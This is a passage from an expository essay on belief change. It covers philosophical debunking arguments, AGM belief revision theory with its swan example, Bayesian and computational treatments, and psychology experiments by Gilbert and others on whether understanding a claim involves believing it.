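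In *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, Neil Sinclair (2018) questions how far the comparison with pills goes. He first argues that a belief can be justified even if an explanation of it never mentions its truth. People are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, though tomorrow's sunrise played no part in causing that belief. Or suppose the H₂O in the pipes has frozen, and this causes Jo to believe that the water in them has frozen. That explanation leaves out the word "water", but it hardly discredits Jo's belief, because water is H₂O. Sinclair also rejects the suggestion that a belief is justified only if the person would not have held it had it been false. Some justified beliefs are false, and a false belief always fails this test.

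He replies to the pill case by supposing that someone learns that a pill gave her the concept X, and she knows nothing else about X. She can't conclude that her beliefs about X have no connection with the truth, because X might be the composition of the pill. Joyce's example is convincing because everyone already assumes that Napoleon was a physical being who existed independently of their minds and had nothing to do with any pills. Joyce's verdict on Waterloo survives this reply, but the reply does show that nobody can condemn a belief by looking only at where it came from. The person judging it must also have some beliefs about its subject that she trusts.

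Sinclair then asks which assumptions are fair. To work out how they know about boulders, people have to assume that they are physical things with sense organs, in a world roughly like the one they seem to see. But someone who claims to communicate with ghosts should not get to assume that their aunt's ghost lives in the attic. Sinclair thinks morality may be more like the boulder case. If what is good has to do with meeting human needs, a capacity that evolved to help people cooperate might well be somewhat sensitive to it. Joyce would refuse to grant this assumption about goodness, and the argument about morality depends on whether he is entitled to refuse.

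Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, accepts that the principles Joyce relied on have met serious challenges, and bases the debunker's argument instead on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one's own thinking is working. On a calibrationist view, people's confidence in a judgement should match how reliable they expect such judgements to be. This view gives a simple and correct answer about Waterloo. If Ruth holds her belief only because she took a pill whose effect doesn't depend on historical facts, she should expect the belief to be about as reliable as a guess.

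*On a Certain Kind of Philosophical Error* also raises the problem from the last section, that the pill could not work without many other beliefs. It is hard to see how either pill could affect someone who lived before 1780 and had never heard of Napoleon. Joyce describes a stronger "concept pill", which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general and leaves the details to random triggers in their surroundings. But he introduced it to illustrate a different point, that evolution might explain why people make moral judgements at all without explaining each one. In any case, the objection does little to weaken the original example, because the person given the pill is a modern reader who already knows what battles are and who Napoleon was. Changing her mind about the result is more like moving Ruth's train by half an hour than like giving Tom a brother.

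### Taking an antidote

The thought experiment also includes an antidote, which removes any belief about who won at Waterloo. Ruth has learned that someone slipped her the "Napoleon lost" pill, and she is considering taking the antidote. If she takes it, she will have used reasoning to pick out the belief and a drug to remove it.

To reason about her belief, Ruth has to decide whether to believe the story about the pill, see that the pill would have had the same effect whoever won, and check whether she has other grounds for thinking that Napoleon lost. The antidote involves none of this reasoning and would work just as well on someone who had spent ten years studying the battle. Ruth has found only that her belief is suspect. Since Napoleon did lose, the antidote would remove a true belief, and she would have to look up the result to get it back.

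In most cases, Ruth only needs to look it up. If she accepts that she can't tell who won, she has already stopped believing that Napoleon lost, for the same reason that the driver who reconsiders the traffic has already changed her estimate. The antidote then has no belief to remove. It is useful only if the belief survives her judgement against it and she keeps catching herself assuming that the French lost. That would be an alienated belief, and McHugh allows that people may be obliged to take steps to get rid of those. Hieronymi similarly allows in a note that an irrational person may have to bring herself to believe fully something she already thinks is true. In these cases, the drug carries out a decision that Ruth reached by reasoning but could not put into effect by reasoning alone, so it is hard to see what she would have to regret.

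A person with a paranoid delusion is in a worse position. She doesn't recognise the reasons against her belief, so she sees no reason to take the antidote. Somebody else has to judge that the belief is unfounded, and the drug will remove the belief whether or not that judgement is right.

Removing a belief also requires less concealment than producing one. Ruth can hardly go on thinking "Napoleon lost, and I believe it only because of a pill", which is why the Credamites have to forget. But she can go on thinking "I have no idea who won, because I took a pill" indefinitely, so she doesn't need to forget taking the antidote. Other evidence would undo its effect. If Ruth still remembers St Helena, she will probably work out that Napoleon lost, as Anna worked out that she had a brother. The effect will last longest if the first pill was the belief's only support, which is also when she has most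 reason to want the belief gone.

Even then, the antidote would leave behind whatever Ruth had concluded from the belief while she held it. She may have decided that her cousin, who insists that Napoleon won, knows nothing about history. After the antidote, she would have no view about the battle but would still have a low opinion of her cousin. To reconsider that opinion, she would have to remember what it was based on and work out whether she has any other grounds for it.

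## A formal procedure for giving up beliefs

Ruth kept her low opinion of her cousin because the antidote removed one belief and left everything she had concluded from it. Anyone who deletes an entry from a database of facts faces the same problem, since other entries may depend on the deleted one or imply it. In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers and computer scientists began to write general rules for such changes. They represented a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, and a rule takes this set and a new sentence and returns a revised set.

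### A black bird in the trap

Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, imagines a database that contains four sentences:

- (a) Every European swan is white.
- (b) The trapped bird is a swan.
- (c) The trapped bird comes from Sweden.
- (d) Sweden is in Europe.

A program that can draw logical inferences will add (e), that the bird in the trap is white. Then somebody sees that the bird is black.

The owner of the database can't simply add this, because it would contradict (e), which the four sentences imply. Dropping any one of the four is enough to avoid the contradiction, and deleting them all would throw away a lot of information that is probably correct. Perhaps some European swans are dark, or the bird is a cormorant or an imported swan. Hardly anyone would conclude that Sweden is outside Europe, but dropping (d) would restore consistency just as well. As Gärdenfors writes, "logical considerations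 alone do not tell you which beliefs to give up".

If she drops (a), she also has to decide whether to keep the weaker sentences it implies, for example that all European swans except the trapped one are white, or that all of them except some Swedish ones are. Each of these is compatible with the black bird.

### The AGM theory

In *On the logic of theory change* (1985), Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out what became the standard theory of belief revision, known as AGM after their initials. Researchers have since used it to judge edits to language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked together on changes in legal codes.

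The theory represents what someone believes by a belief set, K, which contains every sentence that follows logically from it. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of A, then K = Cn(K). Someone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* therefore also believes that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it. A belief set can change in three ways:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it together with the old beliefs, and removes nothing. In symbols, K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
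- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

The drug that left Ruth with no view about the last train was meant to perform a contraction, whereas reading the poster led her to a revision.

Only expansion has a definition in purely logical terms. For the other two, AGM lays down conditions, called postulates, that any reasonable operation should meet. The basic ones for revision are:

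| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The believer accepts the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | The result contains nothing that simply adding p would not have produced. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the old beliefs don't rule p out, the believer adds it and gives up nothing. |
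| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | The believer doesn't end up with a contradiction unless p is one. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K ∗ p = K ∗ q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |

Two supplementary postulates cover two-part news. Revising by "p and q" should give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, if q is consistent with the beliefs held after the first step.

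The postulates for contraction are similar, except for recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which requires that someone who gives up p and then accepts it again gets back all her old beliefs. It is meant to ensure that a contraction loses as little as possible, and it works well enough for a woman who briefly doubts that she has a dollar in her pocket. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case where it fails. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later tells him that she did have a child. Under recovery, he would again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for that was the novel. The contraction left him with the belief "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which he had no reason to hold once he stopped trusting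 the book.

Revision can be built from the other two operations. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, is

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, a believer first gives up enough that "not p" no longer follows, then adds p. When Ruth reads that her train leaves at 11.10, she first gives up her belief that it leaves at 11.40, because that implies it doesn't leave at 11.10. She briefly has no view about the time, then adds the new one. Gärdenfors reports that a contraction doesn't have to satisfy recovery for these two steps to produce a revision that satisfies the six postulates, so the problem with recovery in the example of Cleopatra's children doesn't undermine the theory of revision.

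### Losing as little as possible

The rule "change as little as possible" isn't enough to pick out the right contraction. To remove (e) under this rule, one would keep the largest part of the four-sentence list that doesn't imply it. But four parts are tied for largest, each missing a different sentence.

A rule that treats the four parts equally could keep only the sentences they share, but no sentence appears in all of them, so this would delete the whole list. The rule also removes too much from full belief sets. Alchourrón and Makinson proved that if the new information contradicts the old beliefs, a revision of this kind leaves only the new sentence and its consequences. After seeing a black bird, the owner of the database would lose even unrelated beliefs, such as those about her own name.

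A rule could instead keep just one of the largest parts, but on a full belief set this keeps far too many sentences like "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son." A believer who then revised by something she had believed false would therefore end up with an opinion on every question the language can express.

AGM's own method, partial meet contraction, selects the best of these parts and keeps what the selected ones share. An operation satisfies the basic contraction postulates if and only if it works like this for some way of selecting. The postulates therefore don't determine which parts are best, and the owner of the database still has to decide.

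### Ranking beliefs by entrenchment

Gärdenfors and Makinson supplied this decision with an ordering called epistemic entrenchment, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the believer would give them up. If p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, the ordering has to meet five conditions. The three that matter most here are:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p logically implies q, then p ≤ q. Nobody can give up q and keep p, so giving up p alone is the smaller loss.
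- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ (p and q) or q ≤ (p and q). Giving up "p and q" means giving up at least one of the two, so the pair is as entrenched as its weaker member.

Under the remaining two conditions, sentences that the believer doesn't accept rank at the bottom, and only logical truths can rank at the top.

The ordering then determines the contraction. Unless p is a logical truth, a belief q survives the removal of p exactly when "p or q" is more entrenched than p. This condition is slightly odd, and the logician Hans Rott studied a simpler one, on which q survives when q itself is more entrenched than p. The two conditions can give different contractions, but they lead to the same revisions under the Levi identity.

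Suppose the owner of the database is least sure where the bird came from, so that her ranking from bottom to top is (c), (a), (b), (d). She believes (e) only because of these four sentences, so it is as entrenched as the lowest-ranked of them, (c). The other three rank above (e), so she keeps them and gives up (c). She then adds that the bird isn't white. Together with those three sentences, this implies that the bird doesn't come from Sweden, so she now believes that (c) is false.

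If she had put (a) at the bottom instead, the same steps would have kept (c) and led her to conclude that at least one European swan isn't white. Gärdenfors considers the rule trivial to apply once the ordering is known, and only the ordering differs between the two cases.

It is harder to say where the ranking comes from. Gärdenfors proposed that believers should give up whatever has the least explanatory power and informational value, which usually means keeping natural laws and dropping single facts. That would keep "all European swans are white" and drop a claim about one bird, even though a single bird ought to be able to refute a generalisation about swans. The postulates would equally allow a ranking with (b) at the bottom, which would save the generalisation by denying that the black bird is a swan, a move Popper warned against.

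The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more entrenched belief as "more useful in inquiry or deliberation". In Hieronymi's terms, usefulness is only an extrinsic reason for a belief. A defender of entrenchment could reply that claims with great explanatory power are more likely to be true. This may often be right, but it has to be argued case by case, and if the reply rests on likelihood, probability seems the more direct guide to which beliefs to give up.

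### The swan example with probabilities

In the Bayesian approach, a person has a degree of confidence in each claim and adjusts it as evidence comes in. Her confidence before seeing new evidence is called her prior. Suppose she gives the four sentences priors of 0.9, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.999, and treats them as independent, so that learning whether one is true wouldn't change her confidence in the others.

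The chance that all four are true is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.999, or about 0.846. That leaves about 0.154 for the possibility that at least one is false. The bird can't be black if all four are true, so the evidence rules that possibility out. Suppose also that a non-white bird is equally likely whichever sentences are false. The new probability that (a) is false is then its old probability of being false, 0.1, divided by 0.154, which is about 0.65. For (c), it is 0.05 divided by 0.154, or about 0.32. If she had been less sure where the bird came from and had given (c) a prior of only 0.8, the two would have changed places:

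| Sentence | First prior | Chance it is false after seeing the bird | Second prior | Chance it is false after seeing the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) European swans are white | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| (b) The bird is a swan | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| (c) It comes from Sweden | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| (d) Sweden is in Europe | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.999 | 0.003 |

The figures for each case add up to slightly more than one because more than one sentence may be false.

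The result also depends on the assumption that a non-white bird is equally likely in every case. Even if (a) is false, dark swans may be very rare in Europe, whereas an imported bird may well come from Australia, where black swans are common. If a non-white bird is ten times as likely when any other sentence fails as when (a) alone does, then with the first set of priors, the chance that (a) is false drops to about 0.22 and the chance that (c) is false rises to about 0.72. Estimating that factor of ten requires knowledge of swans beyond logic and the four priors.

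Probabilities can't simply serve as an entrenchment ranking. With the first priors, (a) has a probability of 0.9 and (c) of 0.95, but the chance that both are true is 0.855. Conjunctiveness requires the pair to rank as high as its weaker member, and 0.855 is less than 0.9. The calculation also doesn't remove any belief. It leaves the owner 35 per cent confident that all European swans are white, and she still has to decide whether to keep relying on that belief.

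### Keeping a record of reasons

A ranking or a set of probabilities would not record why Ruth thinks badly of her cousin. In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a program called a truth maintenance system, which does record such reasons. For each sentence it derives, the program stores a justification, which is a list of the sentences used to derive it. A sentence may have several justifications, and it stays in the database as long as all the sentences in at least one of them are still there.

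When someone withdraws a premise, the program follows the links from it. In the swan example, the justification for (e) lists (a), (b), (c) and (d), so withdrawing (c) removes (e). If the program had inferred from (e) that the bird would be easy to spot at dusk, it would remove that too, unless it had some other justification. The program also has to find and remove groups of sentences that support only each other. Otherwise, sentences about a false childhood and an invented brother could justify each other indefinitely.

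A system like this would remove the beliefs that the antidote left in place. Suppose Ruth's brain had stored "Napoleon lost" as a justification for "my cousin is wrong about Waterloo", and stored that belief as the justification for "my cousin knows nothing about history". Withdrawing the first belief would then remove the other two. But if she also remembered her cousin placing the French Revolution in the nineteenth century, she would keep her opinion of him.

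Two people with the same beliefs may revise them differently if they hold them for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does and expects her not to. Someone who knew only which sentences they had accepted could not have predicted this difference. Theories that use belief bases, which are lists of the sentences a person holds independently, can represent it directly.

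Philosophers disagree about whether a rational believer needs records of the reasons for her beliefs. On the foundations theory, she should give up any belief that has lost its justification. On the coherence theory, where a belief came from doesn't matter as long as it fits well with her other beliefs. Gärdenfors has argued for the coherence theory, while Doyle thinks the two theories differ less than they seem to and that tracking reasons is the most direct way to compute a coherent set of beliefs.

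The name "truth maintenance" overstates what the program does, because the program tracks whether beliefs have support, not whether they are true. If the premises are false but consistent, it keeps everything that follows from them. When it finds a contradiction, it can identify the premises responsible, but in the swan example those are just the four sentences the owner started with.

### How hard revision is to compute

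Even a rule that always gives an answer may take too long to use. If a database is built from 50 basic statements, each true or false, there are more than a thousand trillion combinations of truth values. In the worst case, a program might have to search a large share of them to find one that makes every sentence in the database true. Deciding whether such a combination exists is called the satisfiability problem. It belongs to NP, a class of problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check. No known method always finds a solution quickly, and most computer scientists think that no such method exists.

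Revision can be harder than this. In *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992), Eiter and Gottlob study the problem of deciding whether a revised database implies a given sentence. According to *A general approach to belief change in answer set programming* (2009), they showed that for several approaches to revision this problem is Π₂P-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class Π₂P.

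The extra difficulty comes from the requirement to change as little as possible. To show that the revised database doesn't imply a sentence, the program must find a possible situation that fits the new information, makes the sentence false and departs as little as possible from the old beliefs. Checking that no other situation departs less requires another search, which may be as hard as satisfiability, so the program has one hard search inside another.

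Using simple sentences doesn't always make the problem easier. A rule due to the computer scientist Mukesh Dalal picks the situations that reverse the fewest basic statements. *Do Hard SAT-Related Reasoning Tasks Become Easier in the Krom Fragment?* (2017) places this rule in a somewhat easier class, Θ₂P, but shows that it stays just as hard when every sentence has a very short, restricted form that makes satisfiability easy to check. Drawing ordinary inferences from such sentences is quick, so the difficulty comes from finding the smallest change.

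The job can be easier if the owner has ranked a finite list of sentences with no ties. A program can start with the new information, go down the list from the most entrenched sentence, and keep each one that is consistent with everything already kept. In the first swan ranking, it would keep (d), (b) and (a) and reject (c). A list of a thousand sentences takes a thousand satisfiability checks, which is a lot of work but involves no search inside a search. Similarly, *On Mixed Iterated Revisions* (2021) shows that, for a range of operations that work on an ordering, a program can compute a whole sequence of changes with a number of satisfiability checks polynomial in the size of the problem. By contrast, *The Complexity of Nested Counterfactuals and Iterated Knowledge Base Revisions* (Eiter and Gottlob, 1993) shows that questions about hypothetical sequences of revisions are Π₂P-complete,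 and probably harder still if they allow negation inside the sequence.

These are all worst-case results for languages without words like "all" and "some". Modern programs solve many large satisfiability problems quickly. But in a language rich enough for unrestricted statements about all things and how they are related, no program can decide in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent, however long it runs.

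### Harman's objection

In *Change in View*, Harman (1986) identifies the principles of reasoning with principles for changing beliefs and intentions, rather than with principles of logic. He objects to treating belief revision as logic with a few extra rules. He had made much of this case in *Logic and Reasoning* (Harman, 1984).

His main example is modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q. It concerns what follows from what, not what anyone should believe. A rule that anyone who believes both premises should also believe q would have exceptions. The four sentences about the swan imply that the bird is white, but someone who sees that it is black should give up one of the four rather than believe that it is white.

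Even an acceptable conclusion may not be worth drawing. A person who believed every consequence of her beliefs would fill her memory with trivialities, such as that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*, and Harman thinks that a finite mind should avoid this clutter. He also thinks that the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. Someone who notices a contradiction in her beliefs may not have the time or ability to fix it, and she can sensibly live with it while avoiding drawing conclusions from it. A sensible person also believes that at least one of her other beliefs is false, so her beliefs can't all be true.

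The formal theorists partly agree with Harman. Gärdenfors uses the swan example to show that logic doesn't settle what to give up, and AGM uses logic to rule out certain results, not to choose between the rest. Harman's positive view also has something in common with AGM, since he thinks people should change their view only for a positive reason and, other things being equal, as little as possible.

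Levi answers the worry about clutter by saying that a belief set contains the sentences someone is committed to believing, whether or not she ever thinks of them. Once Ruth accepts that the train leaves at 11.10, she is committed to believing that it leaves before 11.15, even if she never thinks of 11.15. Other researchers have built models for believers with limited memory and time, often using a short list of sentences rather than all their consequences. Such a list can also contain a contradiction without committing the believer to every sentence in the language. In AGM, the only inconsistent belief set is the one that contains every sentence.

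Levi's reply answers the charge of clutter, but it changes what the theory is about. A theory of commitments can show that Ruth has gone wrong if she plans to stay for the encore, but it doesn't require her to think about the encore when she reads the poster. The person who expects to be wrong somewhere is a bigger problem. Her belief set is inconsistent because she is committed to each of her beliefs and also to at least one of them being false. Her position is easy to represent with probabilities. If she is 99 per cent confident of each of a hundred independent claims, the chance that they are all true is only about 37 per cent.

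Harman doesn't think people can reason this way in general, because the memory and calculation required grow exponentially with the number of claims. Thirty claims that may depend on each other in any way have more than a billion combinations, each of which needs its own probability. The swan calculation needed only four priors because it assumed independence. But Millgram (1991), in *Harman's hardness arguments*, warns against concluding that a method of revision is rational because its rival is too hard, since both might be bad. A method that nobody can carry out in full may still give the right answers, and people could judge easier methods by how close they come to those answers.

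### What the procedure needs from outside

Once someone has supplied the sentences, the new information and a ranking of the sentences, a program can find the contradiction, trace it to the sentences responsible, drop the lowest-ranked of them and retract whatever depended on it. The language must be simple enough for the program to check consistency and small enough for it to finish. The program can also do the Bayesian calculation, given the priors and the likelihoods. This answers the old complaint that no mechanical procedure could fit a change to the rest of someone's beliefs. Such a program could work out for Tom's surgeon which memories of growing up alone conflict with having an elder brother.

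The success postulate requires the believer to accept any new information, even a misprint. Formal theorists have developed versions of belief revision without this requirement. In one, the believer accepts a new sentence that contradicts old beliefs only if it has more epistemic value than they do. In another, called screened revision, the believer never gives up a set of core beliefs and rejects any new information inconsistent with them. Someone still has to choose the core beliefs, and a conspiracy theorist could include his conspiracy theory among them.

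The program must also distinguish news that corrects an old mistake from news that reports a change in the world. Gärdenfors gives the example of a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Someone who is told that the book is there can conclude that the magazine isn't. If she learns instead that a robot has just put the book on the table, she shouldn't conclude anything about the magazine, which may have been there already. Researchers call the second kind of change updating. Ruth's train also calls for updating, because the railway changed its time in the spring. If she treated the new time as correcting an old error, she would have to doubt her memory of catching the train at 11.40 in February.

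The believer needs a new ranking after each change because entrenchment is relative to a particular belief set. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed postulates for this in 1997. One of them implies that if Ruth hears that the train leaves at 11.25 and then reads that it leaves at 11.10, she should end up with the same beliefs as if she had received only the second report. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there are many proposals for adjusting the ranking, and opinions about them differ widely.

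The program can still drop a true belief. If the trapped bird does come from Sweden and is one of the few dark swans in Europe, the first ranking replaces a true belief with a false one, and the result is still consistent. The encyclopedia contrasts belief revision with formal learning theory, which studies how to reach true beliefs and includes strategies for deciding what to investigate and in what order. In the swan case, a good strategy might be to look for a ring on the bird's leg. With the first set of priors, proof that the bird came from Sweden would raise the chance that (a) is false from 0.65 to about 0.91. A program could calculate in advance that the ring was worth checking, but it would need a person or a camera to read it.

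## Rejecting a false statement while distracted

AGM's success postulate requires a believer to accept whatever new sentence she receives. People often reject claims, but some psychologists think the postulate fairly describes the first moment after someone hears one. On their view, rejecting the claim is a separate step that takes effort and can fail.

### Descartes and Spinoza on understanding a claim

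Suppose a stranger tells Ruth that the station café has closed for good. On the account psychologists take from René Descartes, she first understands the sentence and then accepts or rejects it. On the account they take from Baruch Spinoza, understanding the sentence includes accepting it, so Ruth believes the café has closed as soon as she understands the stranger. She stops believing it if she then remembers buying a coffee there ten minutes ago.

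According to *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by the psychologists Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone, Descartes thought that people can and should understand claims without believing them, while Spinoza thought that they should but can't. On Spinoza's view, people may change their minds later, but they "cannot stop their minds from being changed by contact with those assertions", as the three psychologists write in a passage quoted in Le Moyne College's *Do You Believe Everything You Read or Watch on Media?*.

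If Spinoza was right, giving someone a false belief is easier than removing it. A stranger could tell Ruth that the café had closed while she was too busy to think, and she could go on believing it even if he immediately added that it was untrue. On Descartes's view, the same interruption should leave her with no opinion.

### Gilbert's experiments

Gilbert saw that he could use distraction to test the two accounts. If accepting and rejecting both come after understanding, distraction should interfere with both. If accepting is part of understanding, distraction should interfere only with rejecting. Distracted people would then mistake false claims for true ones, but not true ones for false.

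Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, tried this with claims that nobody could check. Participants thought they were learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, from statements such as "A tica is a fox". Each statement stayed on a screen for eight seconds, and then the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials a tone also sounded, and participants had to respond to it as fast as they could. Later, they had to recall which statements were true. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) reports that the tone made little difference for true statements, which participants recalled correctly 55 per cent of the time without it and 58 per cent with it. For false statements, the figure fell from 55 per cent to 35 with the tone.

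The 1993 experiments measured what people did with the false statements as well as what they remembered. Participants played the part of a trial judge and read aloud two crime reports as the text crawled across a screen. True statements were in black and false ones in red, and the participants knew what the colours meant. The red statements made one crime sound worse and the other more excusable. A stream of digits crawled along below the text. Half of the participants had to press a button whenever they saw a 5, while the others saw the same digits but could ignore them. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the averages in an essay, Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?*:

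| Readers | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for digits | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Not searching | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

The distracted readers recommended prison terms for the two criminals that differed by more than five years, compared with one year for the other readers. The distracted readers also remembered more of the red statements as true, though they did no worse than the others on the black ones. In another of the 1993 experiments, time pressure had a similar effect on how much participants liked a college student they had read false information about.

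Prison terms are better evidence of belief than a memory test, because beliefs guide what people do. The digit search seems to have left people with false beliefs just by using up attention they needed to reject the red statements, without giving them any reason to think those statements were true.

Nearly all of the effect, however, came from the statements that made a crime worse, which added about four years when readers were distracted. The excusing statements took off only about two and a half months. Perhaps the excuses were weak, but automatic belief ought to work in both directions. The experiment was also small. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) gives a figure of 35 participants, though it isn't clear whether that means per group or in total.

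### Claims that clash with what people know

Someone who learns that a tica isn't a fox still knows almost nothing about ticas. She can only remember the original sentence with a note that it is false, and an interruption may make her lose the note. Other claims are informative when they are false. If George doesn't own a television, he is unlike most people and perhaps bookish. Someone can remember this about him without storing the false sentence.

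Hasson and colleagues showed 20 students a series of faces, each with a statement that was true or false of that person. Other people had already rated how informative each statement would be about someone if it was true and if it was false. A tone again made the students misremember false statements as true, but only statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast".

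In their second experiment, 16 students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People generally recognise a word faster when they are already thinking about related ideas. The students took an average of 626 milliseconds to recognise words that fitted the statement, such as "optimist", when they knew the statement was true, 721 when they knew it was false, and 698 when they had not yet been told. If they had believed every statement on reading it, the statements they knew nothing about should have sped up recognition as much as the true ones. A Spinozan could answer that the label "true" strengthened the effect of those statements. The sample is also too small to settle much.

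Gilbert had also used claims that his participants could have no prior opinion about. In *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) instead gave 36 students claims about the real world. Some were obviously false, such as "Soft soap is edible", while others were false but left most people unsure, such as "Toothpaste contains sulfur". Distraction during learning cut correct answers about the second kind from 55 to 45 per cent, much as Gilbert would have predicted. For the obvious falsehoods, correct answers fell from 83 to 79 per cent, which was just short of statistical significance.

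Another experiment in the same series makes it less likely that those students believed for a while that soap was edible and then used their common sense in the test. Thirty-two students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and judged whether a word was spelled correctly. The truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task. Yet when the last word was spelled correctly, they took 893 milliseconds to say so if it made the sentence false, compared with 744 if it made the sentence true. When the word was misspelled and the right answer was "no", the difference was much smaller. The students seem to have started rejecting the false sentences without meaning to, which made them slower to answer "yes" about the spelling.

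*Plausibility matters* (Vorms, Harris and colleagues, 2022) revisited the Hopi experiment with a plan registered in advance, and varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" that Gilbert found didn't hold for the implausible statements, which participants seemed to take as false from the start.

So people can reject some claims with hardly any attention, because they already believe something that conflicts with those claims. But this is only as reliable as their existing beliefs. In the soap experiment, the students' firm opinions were nearly always right. Ruth is just as sure that her train leaves at 11.40, but it leaves at 11.10. If someone mentions the correct time while she is hunting for her phone, she may dismiss it as quickly as the students dismissed the claim that soap is edible.

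### Guesses and hidden beliefs

Some of Gilbert's results may reflect guessing. A participant who missed the word "false" because of the tone may not know whether a tica is a fox. If she has to choose, "true" is a sensible guess, since people mostly tell the truth. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, call this an informed Cartesian account, in which the person has no belief after the interruption and guesses from what she knows about the situation. They point out that police officers, who expect suspects to lie, tend to guess "lie" instead.

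To test this, they showed students silent eight-second clips of people speaking. The word "lie" or "truth" followed each clip, sometimes with a tone to distract the viewer. Later, the students saw a still picture of each speaker and had to recall which word had followed that speaker's clip. One group had to answer "lie" or "truth", and chose "truth" 56 per cent of the time for speakers they had learned about while distracted, against 47 per cent for the rest. The other group could also answer "unsure". With those answers left out, the figures were 51 and 48 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

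This is good evidence that the memory test exaggerates how much people believe, but it explains the prison terms less well. Readers recommending a prison term did not have to choose between "true" and "false", and one who had lost track of which statements were red could have chosen a middling term to be safe. But she might still have given some weight to a statement she thought was probably true, so guessing could account for part of the extra four years.

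The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends Spinoza's side in "Thinking Is Believing" (2014). People take longer to process a sentence such as "the star is not above the cross" than its positive version. Street and Kingstone quote him calling this "a theoretical coup for the Spinozan", but reply that negative sentences take longer because they usually convey less information. In "The Science of Belief" (2021), Nicolas Porot and Mandelbaum argue that one system acquires beliefs automatically and a separate process rejects them. They also think the mind keeps its beliefs in many separate stores, like the fragments that might let Tom believe in his brother only when he fills in forms.

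A Spinozan could account for the soap experiment by supposing that beliefs are held in separate stores. A student might acquire the belief that soap is edible in one store while an older belief in another leads her to answer "false". This is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because a Spinozan could explain away any quick rejection in the same way. It is also doubtful that the new state would be a belief. If it never affects what the student says, infers or eats, it isn't guiding her as a belief would.

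### Careful readers who still use the falsehood

Gilbert's undistracted readers may not have rejected the red statements completely either, since they also gave a slightly longer prison sentence when those statements made the crime worse. Pantazi and colleagues point out that many of his analyses didn't directly test whether undistracted people were biased. In their version, 74 students in Brussels listened to a man and a woman take turns reading two crime reports in French. The researchers had told the students that one speaker would give only false information, taken from unrelated cases. Half the students also had to count every form of the verb *avoir*, "to have".

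The students judged a criminal more harshly when the false statements had made his crime sound worse, and counting verbs made no detectable difference. Both groups misremembered false statements as true more often than the reverse. A second experiment with 43 students, much closer to Gilbert's, used green and red text and a digit search. The results followed the same pattern. However, the distracted students responded correctly on only 18 per cent of the digit trials, so some of them may have largely stopped searching for the digits. The distracted students in the first experiment found about 70 per cent of the verbs, so that experiment is better evidence that distraction wasn't needed for the effect.

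The bias remained in a third experiment with equal numbers of true and false statements. It was much smaller in a fourth, in which students read the extra statements one at a time, each with its label, instead of as part of a story. In a story, a false detail helps to explain the true details around it, and it may be hard to remember later which details were in the voice or colour that marked them as false. Pantazi and colleagues suspect that the bias arises after people have understood a statement, when they remember what it said but forget that it was false. If so, someone could reject a statement as soon as she hears it, as Richter's students seem to have done, but believe it by the time she has to pass sentence.

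Sometimes people remember that a claim was false and use it anyway, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In experiments that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers could repeat the correction afterwards, but when asked what might have caused the explosions, many still mentioned the gas cylinders.

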